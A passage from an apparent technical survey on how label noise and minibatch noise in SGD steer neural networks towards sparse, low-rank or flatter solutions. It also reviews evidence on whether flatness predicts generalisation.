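The weights $h_j$ matter when inputs differ in scale. In the earlier example with the single training input $(1,2)$ and label 1, the ordinary sum of absolute values is lower for the weights $(0,\tfrac12)$ than for $(1,0)$, but the weighted sum is lower for $(1,0)$, so the drift favours the input with the smaller values. When the inputs are equal, the weighted sums tie, as in the coin example, and Adam again breaks the tie in favour of a single input. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* shows that if the $h_j$ are equal, Adam's regulariser in this network amounts to a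 sum of square roots of absolute weights.

### How many examples a sparse rule needs

The sparse solution is better than the dense one only if the true rule is sparse. Li and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ of the $d$ true weights are nonzero and that the inputs are random, either Gaussian or $\pm1$. They prove that SGD with label noise then recovers the true weights, to any chosen accuracy and with high probability, from on the order of $\kappa\ln d$ examples. This holds for almost every starting point, including those with very large parameters.

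Gradient descent without noise does much worse from a large initialization because it trains in the *kernel regime*, where the parameters barely have to move, relative to their size, to fit the data. The network then behaves like its linear approximation at initialization, and gradient descent converges to the perfect fit closest to where it started. In the diagonal network with all $u_j$ and $v_j$ initially equal, this is the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the dense solution in the example above.

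That solution is the projection of the true weight vector onto the space spanned by the training inputs. With $n$ random inputs in $d$ dimensions, the projection captures on average a fraction $n/d$ of the squared length. The expected test error is therefore at least

$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\sum_j (w_j^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the true weight vector, so learning takes a number of examples of order $d$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\kappa=50$, the product $\kappa\ln d$ is about 460, although the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. From 460 examples, gradient descent in the kernel regime would keep at least 95% of the error of a model that always outputs zero.

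The hard part of the proof was showing that the flow does not end at a suboptimal solution. All the stationary points lie where some parameter is zero, on the edge of the region where the flow is defined. For each suboptimal stationary point, Li and colleagues constructed a quantity that increases along the flow near the point but equals minus infinity at the point, so the flow cannot end there.

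### Label noise and the Lasso

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved the first result of this kind, for the simpler model $w_j=\theta_j^2$, which has only non-negative weights. It also allows arbitrarily large initial parameters, but its proof requires about $\kappa^2$ examples and very large label noise. If all parameters start at $\tau$, the noise must be at least of order $\tau^2d^2$, which is 10,000 for $\tau=1$ and $d=100$, while the true weights are 0 or 1. The noise first sharply shrinks all the parameters, and then two stages with smaller learning rates let the weights whose true value is 1 grow back.

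HaoChen and colleagues attribute the effect to the random step in $\theta_j$ being proportional to $\theta_j$. A parameter that is already small therefore receives little noise and tends to stay small. Isotropic Gaussian noise does not shrink with the parameters. HaoChen and colleagues prove that with at most $d/3$ examples, the parameters typically have no stationary distribution under such noise, even if all the true weights are zero.

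*Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) analyses the same model more closely. The *Lasso* is a standard method for sparse regression that minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the sum of absolute weights. Label noise is linked to the Lasso through its effect on the logarithm of $\theta_j$. Random steps proportional to $\theta_j$ multiply it by factors such as 1.1 and 0.9. These factors average to 1, but applying one of each leaves 99% of the original value, so the logarithm falls on average.

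In continuous time, with full-batch gradients, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every label and a loss of $\frac1{4n}\|Xw-y\|^2$, the weights obey

$$d\log w=-\nabla_w\Big(\frac1n\|Xw-y\|^2+\rho\sum_jh_jw_j\Big)dt+\text{noise},\qquad \rho=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The function in brackets is a weighted Lasso objective with the same $h_j$ as in the sharpness. The penalty comes entirely from the fall in the logarithm.

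Whether the weights end up nonzero on the right inputs depends on the data and on the noise level. Let $S$ be the set of inputs that the true rule uses. The columns of $X$ for these inputs must be linearly independent, and every unused input $k$ must satisfy a *domination condition*:

$$h_k>\sum_{j\in S}c_{kj}h_j ,$$

where the $c_{kj}$ are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of input $k$ from the inputs in $S$. In words, input $k$ must cost more than the combination of used inputs that best imitates it. For independent Gaussian inputs and plenty of examples, the $c_{kj}$ are close to zero and the condition holds easily. With one example and two positive inputs, it selects the smaller input, as above, and fails if the two are equal.

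For such Gaussian inputs, the Lasso solution lowers each nonzero weight by about $\rho/2$. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is below about twice the smallest true weight, the unused weights shrink to zero exponentially fast, while the others keep fluctuating around the Lasso solution within a distance of order $\sqrt\rho$. If $\rho$ is above about twice the largest true weight, every weight goes to zero and the network outputs only zero. The theorem doesn't cover noise levels in between.

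An experiment tested this with 40 examples, 100 inputs and four nonzero weights, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a label-noise variance of 0.001. From the same starting point, gradient descent and SGD both failed to find the sparse rule without label noise but found it with label noise, to an accuracy of about 0.0016 and with no visible difference between the two methods.

| | HaoChen and colleagues | Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
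|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 or 1 | Non-negative | Any sign |
| Label noise | Extremely large | Below a threshold set by the true weights | Any fixed level |
| Learning rate | Three stages | Continuous-time approximation | Constant, below an unspecified threshold |
| Condition on the data | About $\kappa^2$ Gaussian examples | Domination condition | About $\kappa\ln d$ Gaussian or $\pm1$ examples |

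HaoChen and colleagues point out that the Lasso also recovers the sparse rule from a near-optimal number of examples, so these results don't make label noise the best method for sparse regression. The model is interesting because training finds a sparse rule without an explicit sparsity penalty.

### Low-rank matrices and straighter curves

Blanc and colleagues gave three examples of simplification in other models, with varying degrees of proof. The first is the matrix-recovery experiment mentioned earlier, a task called *matrix sensing*. The hidden matrix was 100 by 100 and had rank 5, so its columns were combinations of only five vectors. A symmetric matrix of this size has 5,050 free entries, but the training data were only 2,500 random measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries, so many matrices fitted them all.

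The network represents the matrix as $UU^\top$, where $U$ is also 100 by 100. Averaged over random measurements, the regulariser is $2(d+1)$ times the sum of the squared entries of $U$. This sum equals the sum of the singular values of $UU^\top$, so the drift acts on the singular values much as it acts on the weights in the diagonal network, and tends to leave only a few nonzero. Blanc and colleagues started training from the identity matrix, which has full rank. Without label noise, training fitted the measurements but the test error stayed large, whereas adding label noise of variance 0.1 brought the test error to zero. They did not prove that 2,500 measurements are enough for this average to approximate the actual regulariser well.

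Their second example is a two-layer ReLU network with one input and one output, in which each hidden unit adds a bend to the graph. After rescaling has balanced a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, its contribution to the sharpness is proportional to the size of its bend, for a given position. Unnecessary bends therefore have a cost. Blanc and colleagues prove that if the graph switches between curving upwards and curving downwards more often than the data require, some small change of the parameters keeps the fit and lowers the regulariser. (For this, they set the slope of ReLU at its kink to zero.)

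In experiments with 12 data points, five networks trained without label noise fitted the points with visibly different curves. Ten networks trained with label noise, also from random starting points, nearly joined the points with straight lines. In a separate run, the length of the learned curve levelled off at about 5.2 without label noise. With label noise, the network first fitted the data and then, much more slowly, shortened the curve to about 4.3.

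The effect disappears if only one layer of the ReLU network is trainable. If only the outgoing weights are trained, the output is linear in the parameters, so its gradient is the same at all parameter values. The sharpness is therefore constant, and there is no direction of decreasing sharpness for SGD to drift in. The same is true of ordinary linear regression. Drift towards simpler functions occurs only in models whose output gradients change with the parameters.

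The third example has a single training point and tanh hidden units. At a local minimum of the regulariser along the zero-loss set, every hidden unit either contributes nothing to the output or contributes the same amount as all the other active units. A much smaller network could therefore produce the same output as the wide one on that point.

### A class of networks in which all units agree

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, extended this kind of result to many training points. They also proved that training reaches the lowest sharpness from any starting point. Their network adds up $m$ hidden units,

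$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m\phi(\theta_j\cdot x),$$

and the theorem requires the following:

- Training changes only the incoming weights $\theta_j$. All outgoing weights stay at 1.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, so there are at most as many examples as input dimensions.
- The first and third derivatives of the activation $\phi$ are positive everywhere. The function $z^3+z$ qualifies, but ReLU and tanh do not.
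- For some constant $\beta>0$, the inequality $\beta\phi''\le(\phi')^2\phi'''$ holds everywhere. This controls the speed of convergence.

For inputs of length 1, the sharpness is proportional to the sum of $\phi'(\theta_j\cdot x_i)^2$ over all units and examples. At a stationary point on the zero-loss set, its gradient must be a combination of the output gradients, with some coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each example. Written out for unit $j$, this means

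$$\sum_i\phi'(\theta_j\cdot x_i)\,\phi''(\theta_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\phi'(\theta_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

Because the inputs are linearly independent, the coefficients of each $x_i$ must match. $\phi'$ is never zero, so it cancels, leaving $\phi''(\theta_j\cdot x_i)=\alpha_i$ for every unit $j$. Since $\phi''$ is strictly increasing, all units must have the same value of $\theta_j\cdot x_i$. For example, with ten units, $\phi(z)=z^3+z$ and a label of 20, each unit ends at $z=1$ and contributes 2.

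The drift therefore has only one possible outcome on the training data, and every stationary point has the lowest possible sharpness. Gatmiry and colleagues also show that the sharpness is convex along the zero-loss set near its stationary points, so the final approach is exponentially fast. SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$ steps.

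How simple the function is on new inputs depends on the initial weights. Every gradient with respect to $\theta_j$ is a linear combination of the training inputs, so training never changes the part of $\theta_j$ perpendicular to all of them. If the weights start with no perpendicular part, all units end up with the same weight vector $\theta$, and the network computes $m\,\phi(\theta\cdot x)$, which depends on a single direction of the input. Otherwise, the units agree on the training data but can respond differently to a new input outside the span of the training inputs.

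In small experiments with more examples than input dimensions, where the theorem does not apply, the units still became more alike. With six examples in five dimensions, the matrix of values $\theta_j\cdot x_i$ approached rank two, the lowest rank that could fit the data. With 15 examples in ten dimensions, the 30 units formed clusters.

### Leaving the lazy regime

That proof fixes the outgoing weights, which is a serious restriction. Zhang and colleagues let both layers train but made the network linear. They asked how label noise moves such a network from the *lazy regime*, another name for the kernel regime, to the *rich regime*, in which the hidden units change substantially.

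In the lazy regime, by their definition, no unit's incoming weight vector has moved further than $1/\sqrt m$ from its starting point, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. They prove that with high probability all units have left this range after

$$T_1=\frac{384\sqrt{\log m}}{\sigma^2\eta^2\sqrt m}$$

steps. The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs of bounded length, a very small learning rate and a width of at least order $1/\sqrt\eta$. The input dimension must exceed a constant but be much smaller than the width. The true weight vector must be no longer than $m^{-1/4}$.

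Leaving the lazy regime in this sense is a modest change. With 10,000 units, the limit is a distance of 0.01, while the incoming weight vectors start with a length of about 1. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\eta=0.001$, the formula gives about 47 million steps.

Separate arguments cover the rest of the transition. Zhang and colleagues replaced the label noise with an artificial process in which each outgoing weight jumps between three values, and proved that this process shrinks the mean squared length of the incoming weight vectors to at most $\sqrt\eta$ within $1/\eta^2$ steps. They then assumed the stronger condition that every weight vector has a length of at most $\sqrt\eta$, and continued with plain gradient descent. From there, the units turn towards the true weight vector and the network converges to it.

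That last part also assumes at least $1/\eta^2$ examples, far more than the input dimension. With that many Gaussian inputs, only one linear function fits the data. The analysis therefore describes how the hidden units come to share one direction, but it doesn't address how noise selects a simple function from many that fit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same transition in WideResNets, a family of image classifiers, trained on 64 images from CIFAR-10. With label noise, the first layer's weights shrank and the loss curves departed from those of the network's linear approximation, which they had stayed close to without the noise. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped labels, removing a given share of the parameters after training reduced accuracy less than in a network trained without flips.

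### Collapse onto smaller networks

Noise can also simplify a network that does not fit its data. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) studied *invariant sets*, regions of parameter space that SGD never leaves after entering them, whatever batches it draws. In one kind, a particular hidden unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. If the activation function is zero at zero, the gradients of these parameters are also zero on every example. In another kind, two units in the same layer have identical weights, so they receive identical gradients and remain identical. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function.

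*Stochastic collapse* is the attraction of SGD towards such a set. It works through the logarithm, as in the Lasso result. Near the set, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so the logarithm of the distance falls on average, while the slope of the loss may push the other way. In one dimension, with the invariant set at $\theta=0$, Chen and colleagues show that the set attracts the parameters if

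$$L''(0)+\tfrac12D''(0)>0,$$

where $D$ is half the noise variance of the gradient times the learning rate, divided by the batch size. Since $D''(0)$ is positive when there is noise near the set, the condition can hold even if $L''(0)$ is negative. Strong enough noise can thus hold the parameters at a local maximum of the training loss.

The two-parameter model $f=uv\,x$, trained on the input 1 with label 1, shows how much noise this takes. Near $u=v=0$, a step with label error $\xi$ multiplies $u+v$ by $1+\eta+\eta\xi$. If the error is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, one step with each sign multiplies $u+v$ by $(1+\eta)^2-\eta^2\sigma^2$, which is below 1 only if $\sigma^2>2/\eta+1$. At $\eta=0.05$, $\sigma$ must exceed 6.4, more than six times the label. With the noise of $\sigma=0.5$ used earlier, the network moves away from zero and fits the label.

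Chen and colleagues show that a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, balanced layers and a particular form of gradient noise fails to learn any component of the target whose strength is below $\eta\zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ is the size of the noise. This helps if the weak components are errors in the training data, but the network would also fail to learn weak components of the true rule.

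In the image classifiers VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100, both with a smooth activation in place of ReLU, units in many layers collapsed into large clusters with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, as did a longer initial phase at a high learning rate, even after the training loss had levelled off. The longer phase also gave higher test accuracy once the learning rate was lowered. Batch size had no such consistent effect, although in theory it affects the noise as much as the learning rate does.

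Unlike the drift, stochastic collapse can occur without a zero-loss set, and it can raise the training loss by removing units needed to fit the data. It also requires enough noise to overcome any outward push from the loss, whereas weaker label noise only slows the drift. The two can coincide in parts of the network that are not needed to fit the data. In the diagonal network with label noise, for example, the unused weights shrink to zero while the others maintain the fit. Minibatch noise alone can cause collapse only while some training error remains.

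## Does the drift always lead to flatter solutions, and are flatter solutions better?

Noise can also drive a network towards sharper solutions, and some of the flattest solutions give wrong answers on almost every new input. Label noise reduces sharpness because the gradient noise it causes has a covariance proportional to the Hessian at a perfect fit. In a network with one output, this holds whenever the label errors have the same variance on every example. But most networks have several outputs, such as one for each class, and the labels may be noisier for some outputs than for others, in which case the covariance may not be proportional to the Hessian.

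### Unequal noise across outputs

Suppose the network has outputs $f_1,\dots,f_m$, the loss is half the squared error summed over them, and the error in label $k$ has variance $\sigma_k^2$, independently of the others. Let $H_k=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_k(x_i)\nabla f_k(x_i)^\top$ be the contribution of output $k$ to the Hessian. At a perfect fit, with one example per step,

$$H=\sum_k H_k,\qquad \Sigma=\sum_k\sigma_k^2H_k .$$

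If every $\sigma_k$ equals $\sigma$, the noise covariance $\Sigma$ is $\sigma^2H$. If the $\sigma_k$ differ, $\Sigma$ weights the outputs unequally, so it is generally not proportional to $H$.

Adding a second output to the two-parameter example is enough to reverse the drift. Let $f_1=uv_1x$ and $f_2=uv_2x$, and train on the input 1 with labels 1 and 0. The perfect fits are $uv_1=1$, $v_2=0$, and they all compute the same function. Their sharpness is $2u^2+v_1^2$, which is smallest at $u^4=\tfrac12$, where it equals 2.83. Near a perfect fit, for small steps, the imbalance $u^2-v_1^2-v_2^2$ changes on average by

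$$\eta^2\big[\sigma_1^2v_1^2-(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)\,u^2\big]$$

per step. The drift therefore stops at $u^4=\sigma_1^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)$, which is the flattest point only if $\sigma_1=\sigma_2$. With $\sigma_1=0.1$ and $\sigma_2=1$, a network that starts at the flattest point drifts to $u=0.32$, $v_1=3.2$, and its sharpness rises from 2.8 to 10.2. Reducing $\sigma_1$ further raises the final sharpness without limit.

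The kicks from the noisy second output have size $\sigma_2u$, so they weaken as $u$ shrinks, but a smaller $u$ requires a larger $v_1$. The drift ends where the mean squared kick, $\sigma_1^2(u^2+v_1^2)+\sigma_2^2u^2$, is smallest.

### The smallest fluctuation instead of the lowest sharpness

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a much larger model of this kind, a linear network with any number of layers and outputs. They did not analyse the training steps themselves. Instead they assumed, on the basis of earlier work on SGD at finite learning rates, that SGD minimises

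$$F_\eta(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb E_B\|\nabla L_B(\theta)\|^2 ,$$

where the average runs over batches $B$. They call this assumption an ansatz. As $\eta$ goes to zero, it selects the lowest-loss solutions with the smallest *gradient fluctuation*, the mean squared batch gradient.

With one example per step, the fluctuation at such a solution is $\sum_k\sigma_k^2\operatorname{tr}H_k$, whereas the sharpness is $\sum_k\operatorname{tr}H_k$. The two are proportional if all outputs are equally noisy, and can differ greatly if they are not. (Xu and colleagues use "label noise" in a broad sense that includes fixed errors the network can't fit. In that case, the solutions have the lowest possible loss but not zero loss.)

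In the deep linear network, all minimisers of this objective have the same sharpness, whatever the initial parameters. They are the flattest solutions if and only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs. Otherwise the sharpness grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance, at least as fast as the square root of that ratio and at most in proportion to the ratio itself. For a three-layer network that learns to copy two inputs, with noise of standard deviation 10 in one output and 0.1 in the other, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives a sharpness of about 258, whereas the flattest solution has a sharpness of 12. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier theories of label noise considered only one output, where this imbalance cannot occur.

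In their experiments, three-layer linear networks reached the minimum sharpness when the noise was isotropic and became much sharper when it was not. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through stopped the sharpening, which is good evidence that the noise caused it. They saw the same trend in fully connected networks (MLPs), recurrent networks and transformers, for both regression and classification. At very large imbalances the sharpness levelled off, which they attribute to training ending before it reached the sharpest solutions.

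These nonlinear networks were small and the noise was strong. The transformer, for example, read sequences of four items and learned from labels generated by a larger random network. In one condition, the noise had a standard deviation of 4 in every output. In the other, it was 4 in one output and 0.04 in the rest, so there was less noise overall as well as more imbalance. According to the theory, only the imbalance affects the final sharpness, but the total noise could affect how far the network drifts in a finite run.

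Xu and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism makes language models sharper, because words such as "the" are easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not, but they did not test this on a language model. Their theory also covers only small learning rates, and they note that very large rates might suppress the sharpening.

The data can also influence the sharpness in other ways, since some tasks require a sharper solution than others. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) derives an estimate of the final sharpness from the training data and the depth of the network. The estimate gave reasonable predictions for linear and tanh networks trained on random two-class subsets of standard datasets.

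### Balance along symmetries

The small example with two outputs has a rescaling symmetry between $u$ and the pair $v_1$, $v_2$. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated how noise moves a network along such symmetries without assuming that SGD minimises anything.

They consider symmetries that multiply the parameters by $e^{sA}$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix and $s$ is any number. For rescaling, $A$ is diagonal, with entries of 1 for one group of weights and $-1$ for the other. Gradient flow conserves the quantity $C=\theta^\top A\theta$, which for a single unit is the familiar $u^2-v^2$. At a minimum of the loss, an SGD step with batch size $B$ changes it on average by

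$$\frac{\eta^2}{B}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma A).$$

They call this movement a *Noether flow*, after Emmy Noether, whose theorem links symmetries to conserved quantities. For rescaling, noise in the first group of weights raises $C$ and noise in the second group lowers it. Enlarging a group of weights also shrinks its gradients and therefore its noise, so the movement is self-correcting. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, unless the noise has no effect on $C$, each set of parameters connected by the symmetry has a single balance point, and the noise pushes the parameters towards it.

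The balance point may lie at infinity. For example, if normalisation makes the output independent of the overall size of some weights, noise always increases their size, and without weight decay the weights keep growing.

The fluctuation $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ changes at the rate $-2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma A)$ along the symmetry, so it is smallest at the balance point. This calculation supports the assumption of Xu and colleagues for symmetry directions.

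In experiments with two-layer linear networks, SGD came close to the predicted balance, while gradient descent from the same start ended more than a factor of ten away from it. SGD found flatter solutions than gradient descent on some datasets and sharper ones on others. Ziyin and colleagues also trained a two-layer tanh network to copy 40 inputs, with noise variance 5 in one output and 1 in the others. The features SGD learned matched the prediction for a linear network well, but the features gradient descent learned were completely different.

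The balance point does not depend on where training starts along the symmetry, but the learned function may depend on the starting point, as it does in the four-parameter model with one training example. In the deep linear model, all the lowest-loss solutions compute the same linear function if the training inputs span all input directions, so the network can become much sharper without making worse predictions.

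When minibatch sampling is the only source of noise, the noise vanishes at a perfect fit, so there is no balance point to reach there. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this but consider perfect fits irrelevant to large language models, which are trained on far more text than they can store.

### Drift that never settles

Damian and colleagues showed that for noise of arbitrary structure, the drift at each point is the negative gradient of a weighted sum of Hessian entries, with the weights held fixed. The weights depend on the noise and the Hessian at that point, so they change as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues also constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. SGD cannot always be lowering a fixed function in this example, because it keeps returning to the same place.

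A valley with a two-dimensional floor shows how such a cycle can arise. Let $(p,q)$ be the position on the floor, within a distance of 1 from the centre, and suppose there are four steep directions:

| Curvature of the steep direction | Variance of the jitter, in some small unit | Resulting push |
|---|---|---|
| $3+p$ | $2+q$ | lowers $p$ |
| $3-p$ | $2-q$ | raises $p$ |
| $3+q$ | $2-p$ | lowers $q$ |
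| $3-q$ | $2+p$ | raises $q$ |

Each push is proportional to the variance of the jitter, so $p$ moves at a rate proportional to $(2-q)-(2+q)=-2q$ and $q$ at a rate proportional to $(2+p)-(2-p)=2p$. The point $(p,q)$ therefore moves in a circle around the centre. The sharpness is 12 everywhere on the floor, and the gradient fluctuation, which is proportional to the sum of curvature times variance, is also constant, so neither can explain the movement.

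The noise in this example is artificial, whereas Damian and colleagues obtained a cycle from the random choice of training examples. Such a cycle cannot pass through perfect fits, because minibatch noise is zero there. It also does not contradict the results for label noise of equal strength, for which the sharpness is a fixed regulariser.

### How minibatch noise can rule out sharp solutions

Minibatch noise can favour flatter solutions without any drift along the zero-loss set, by making sharp ones unstable. Suppose a displacement $\delta$ from a perfect fit shrinks by the factor $1-\eta a_i$ when SGD picks example $i$, where $a_i$ is the curvature of the loss on that example. If the $a_i$ have mean $h$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $\delta^2$ is multiplied at each step by

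$$(1-\eta h)^2+\eta^2s^2 .$$

The average grows if this exceeds 1. For full-batch gradient descent, $s=0$ and the limit on the curvature is $h=2/\eta$. In the earlier two-parameter example with inputs $\sqrt{0.5}$ and $\sqrt{1.5}$, $s$ is half of $h$, which lowers the limit to $1.6/\eta$. At $\eta=0.05$, the limit is 32 instead of 40.

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as selecting solutions with low sharpness and low *non-uniformity*, which corresponds to $s$. *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022) uses the structure of minibatch noise to derive a limit on sharpness alone, which depends on the learning rate and batch size. But a stability limit only excludes solutions above it, without ranking those below it.

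### The same function at any sharpness

The idea that flat minima generalise better (give lower errors on new inputs) predates the theory of the drift. Many researchers reasoned that if small changes to the parameters barely affect the training loss, the small difference between training data and new data should not matter much either.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used rescaling to argue against this idea. They proved that any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to make the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and therefore the trace, arbitrarily large without changing the test error. Rescaling can therefore make the better of two networks the sharper one. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help, because rescaling stretches this region without limit. They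 found that the volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers.

One reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling cannot affect, such as *adaptive sharpness*, the rise in loss when each parameter changes in proportion to its own size. For a single unit that computes $uvx$, random relative changes of size $\rho$ raise the loss at the perfect fit by about $\rho^2(uv)^2$, which, unlike ordinary sharpness, depends only on the product $uv$. Another reply is that label noise of equal strength drives the unit to its flattest rescaling, where the sharpness is $2|uv|$.

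*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) showed that different versions of adaptive sharpness can favour different functions in the diagonal linear network. With one choice of scaling, the average rise in loss measures the sum of the absolute weights, which is a good guide to test error if the true rule is sparse. With the same scaling, the worst-case rise measures the largest absolute weight, which suits a rule that uses all inputs about equally. No single measure of sharpness can therefore predict the test error for every kind of data.

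### Flattest networks that memorise

Rescaling shows that good solutions can be sharp, but not whether the flattest solutions are always good. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that they are not always good, even in two-layer ReLU networks. In their task, each input consists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or $-1$, and the label is the product of the first two.

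Let the hidden units have biases, and let $R=\sqrt{d+1}$ be the length of an input with a 1 appended for the bias. If the active units have outputs $a_j$ and outgoing weights $v_j$, the squared gradient of the network's output is

$$\sum_j\big(v_j^2R^2+a_j^2\big)\;\ge\;2R\sum_j|v_ja_j|\;\ge\;2R ,$$

since the contributions $v_ja_j$ must add up to 1 or $-1$. No perfect fit can therefore have a sharpness below $2R$, which is about 11 for $d=30$.

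Two different networks reach this minimum. One has four active units, one for each combination of the first two input coordinates, and is correct on every input. The other has one unit per training example, which switches on only for that example. This network is correct on the 100 training examples but outputs zero on the more than one billion other inputs. Since label noise reduces only the sharpness, it does not favor the first network over the second.

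The memorising network needs biases. Without a bias, a ReLU unit is active on exactly one of an input and its negative, except at the boundary, so it responds to about half of all inputs and cannot respond to just one. Wen and colleagues proved that all the flattest networks without biases generalise, with a test error of order $d/n$ up to logarithmic factors, once there are somewhat more than $d$ examples.

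They also trained networks with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced to lower both loss and sharpness. SAM takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient at the original parameters. With one example per step and small step sizes, SAM reduces the trace of the Hessian, as label noise does.

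| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM find one that does? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, given a suitable training set | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its predictions on new inputs were much worse, and they began to get even worse after 4,000 passes through the data. In the network with layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs separately for each input, SAM generalised almost perfectly even though a memorising solution was just as flat. Some property of the training other than sharpness must have led SAM to the solution that generalises, but Wen and colleagues do not know which. Their experiments used SAM, so they don't show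 which solution label noise would have led to.

### Sharpness and test error in trained networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatter solutions have lower test error in larger networks. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error across models with the same architecture and training set. This correlation is 1 if the flatter of two models always has the lower test error, and $-1$ if it always has the higher one.

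Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 versions of CLIP (a model pretrained on images and captions) that were trained further on ImageNet, the flatter ones had consistently higher errors on sketches and other unusual images. The learning rate is a likely reason, because larger rates tend to produce flatter solutions but also damage pretrained features that work well on unusual images.

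They also compared 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random seed and performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set designed to expose reliance on shallow cues such as shared words. Sharpness barely predicted which copies relied on these cues, and its correlation with error rate never exceeded 0.04. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the problem of training-consistent goals, because the copies behaved alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere.

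Many of these models did not fit their training data exactly, and the main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, not the trace that label noise reduces. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, kept those with at most 1% training error, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test errors. Across all ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or $-0.36$, depending on whether the measure normalised the network's outputs. For the vision transformers, it was as low as $-0.68$.

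These results compare different networks, so they do not directly show what happens when noise makes a particular network flatter. However, they indicate that the sharpness of a finished network is a poor predictor of its test error unless one also knows how the network was trained.

Recent papers disagree about whether a better measure would solve the problem. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures meant to predict generalisation are fragile, while *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measures the volume of minima in networks trained on MNIST and again concludes that sharp minima can generalise.

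Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combined sharpness with a measure of the network's complexity. They tested sixteen such pairs and found that well-chosen pairs explained much of the variation in generalisation across a range of settings. The result depended strongly on the size of the parameter changes used to measure sharpness. Even well-chosen pairs failed in some cases, and Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether explaining those cases requires better measurements of these two factors or a third factor.

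## How large is the effect in real networks?

Damian and colleagues published the most direct test on a real network alongside their theorem in 2021. They flipped an image classifier's training labels at random with probability 0.2, and this noise moved the classifier from a solution with 48% test accuracy to one within 1% of what ordinary SGD achieves. The drift can therefore be large when label noise is added deliberately, but experiments with more ordinary training give much weaker evidence that noise determines which solution a network reaches.

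### Leaving two bad solutions

Damian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay. They prepared two starting points that classified every training image correctly but did poorly on new ones. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. For the second, they trained the network to memorise random labels and then trained it on the true ones, reaching a test accuracy of 48%.

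From each starting point, they ran SGD with random label flips for another 1,000 passes through the data, about 195,000 steps. The network left both solutions and its sharpness fell. Its test accuracy reached that of minibatch SGD from random initial parameters in the first case and came within 1% of it in the second. Higher learning rates had stronger effects, as the theory predicts. Since the drift per step scales as $\eta^2$ for small steps, a rate of 1 gives 2,500 times as much drift per step as 0.02, the lowest rate they tried.

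Minibatch SGD alone should have stayed at either starting point. Cross-entropy loss with ordinary labels has no finite minimum, so Damian and colleagues prepared both starting points with *label smoothing*, which spreads a fixed fifth of each label's weight over the classes. A network that outputs exactly these smoothed labels has zero gradient on every example, so minibatch noise vanishes there, as it does at zero loss with squared error. Switching from smoothed labels to randomly flipped ones added noise without changing the average loss.

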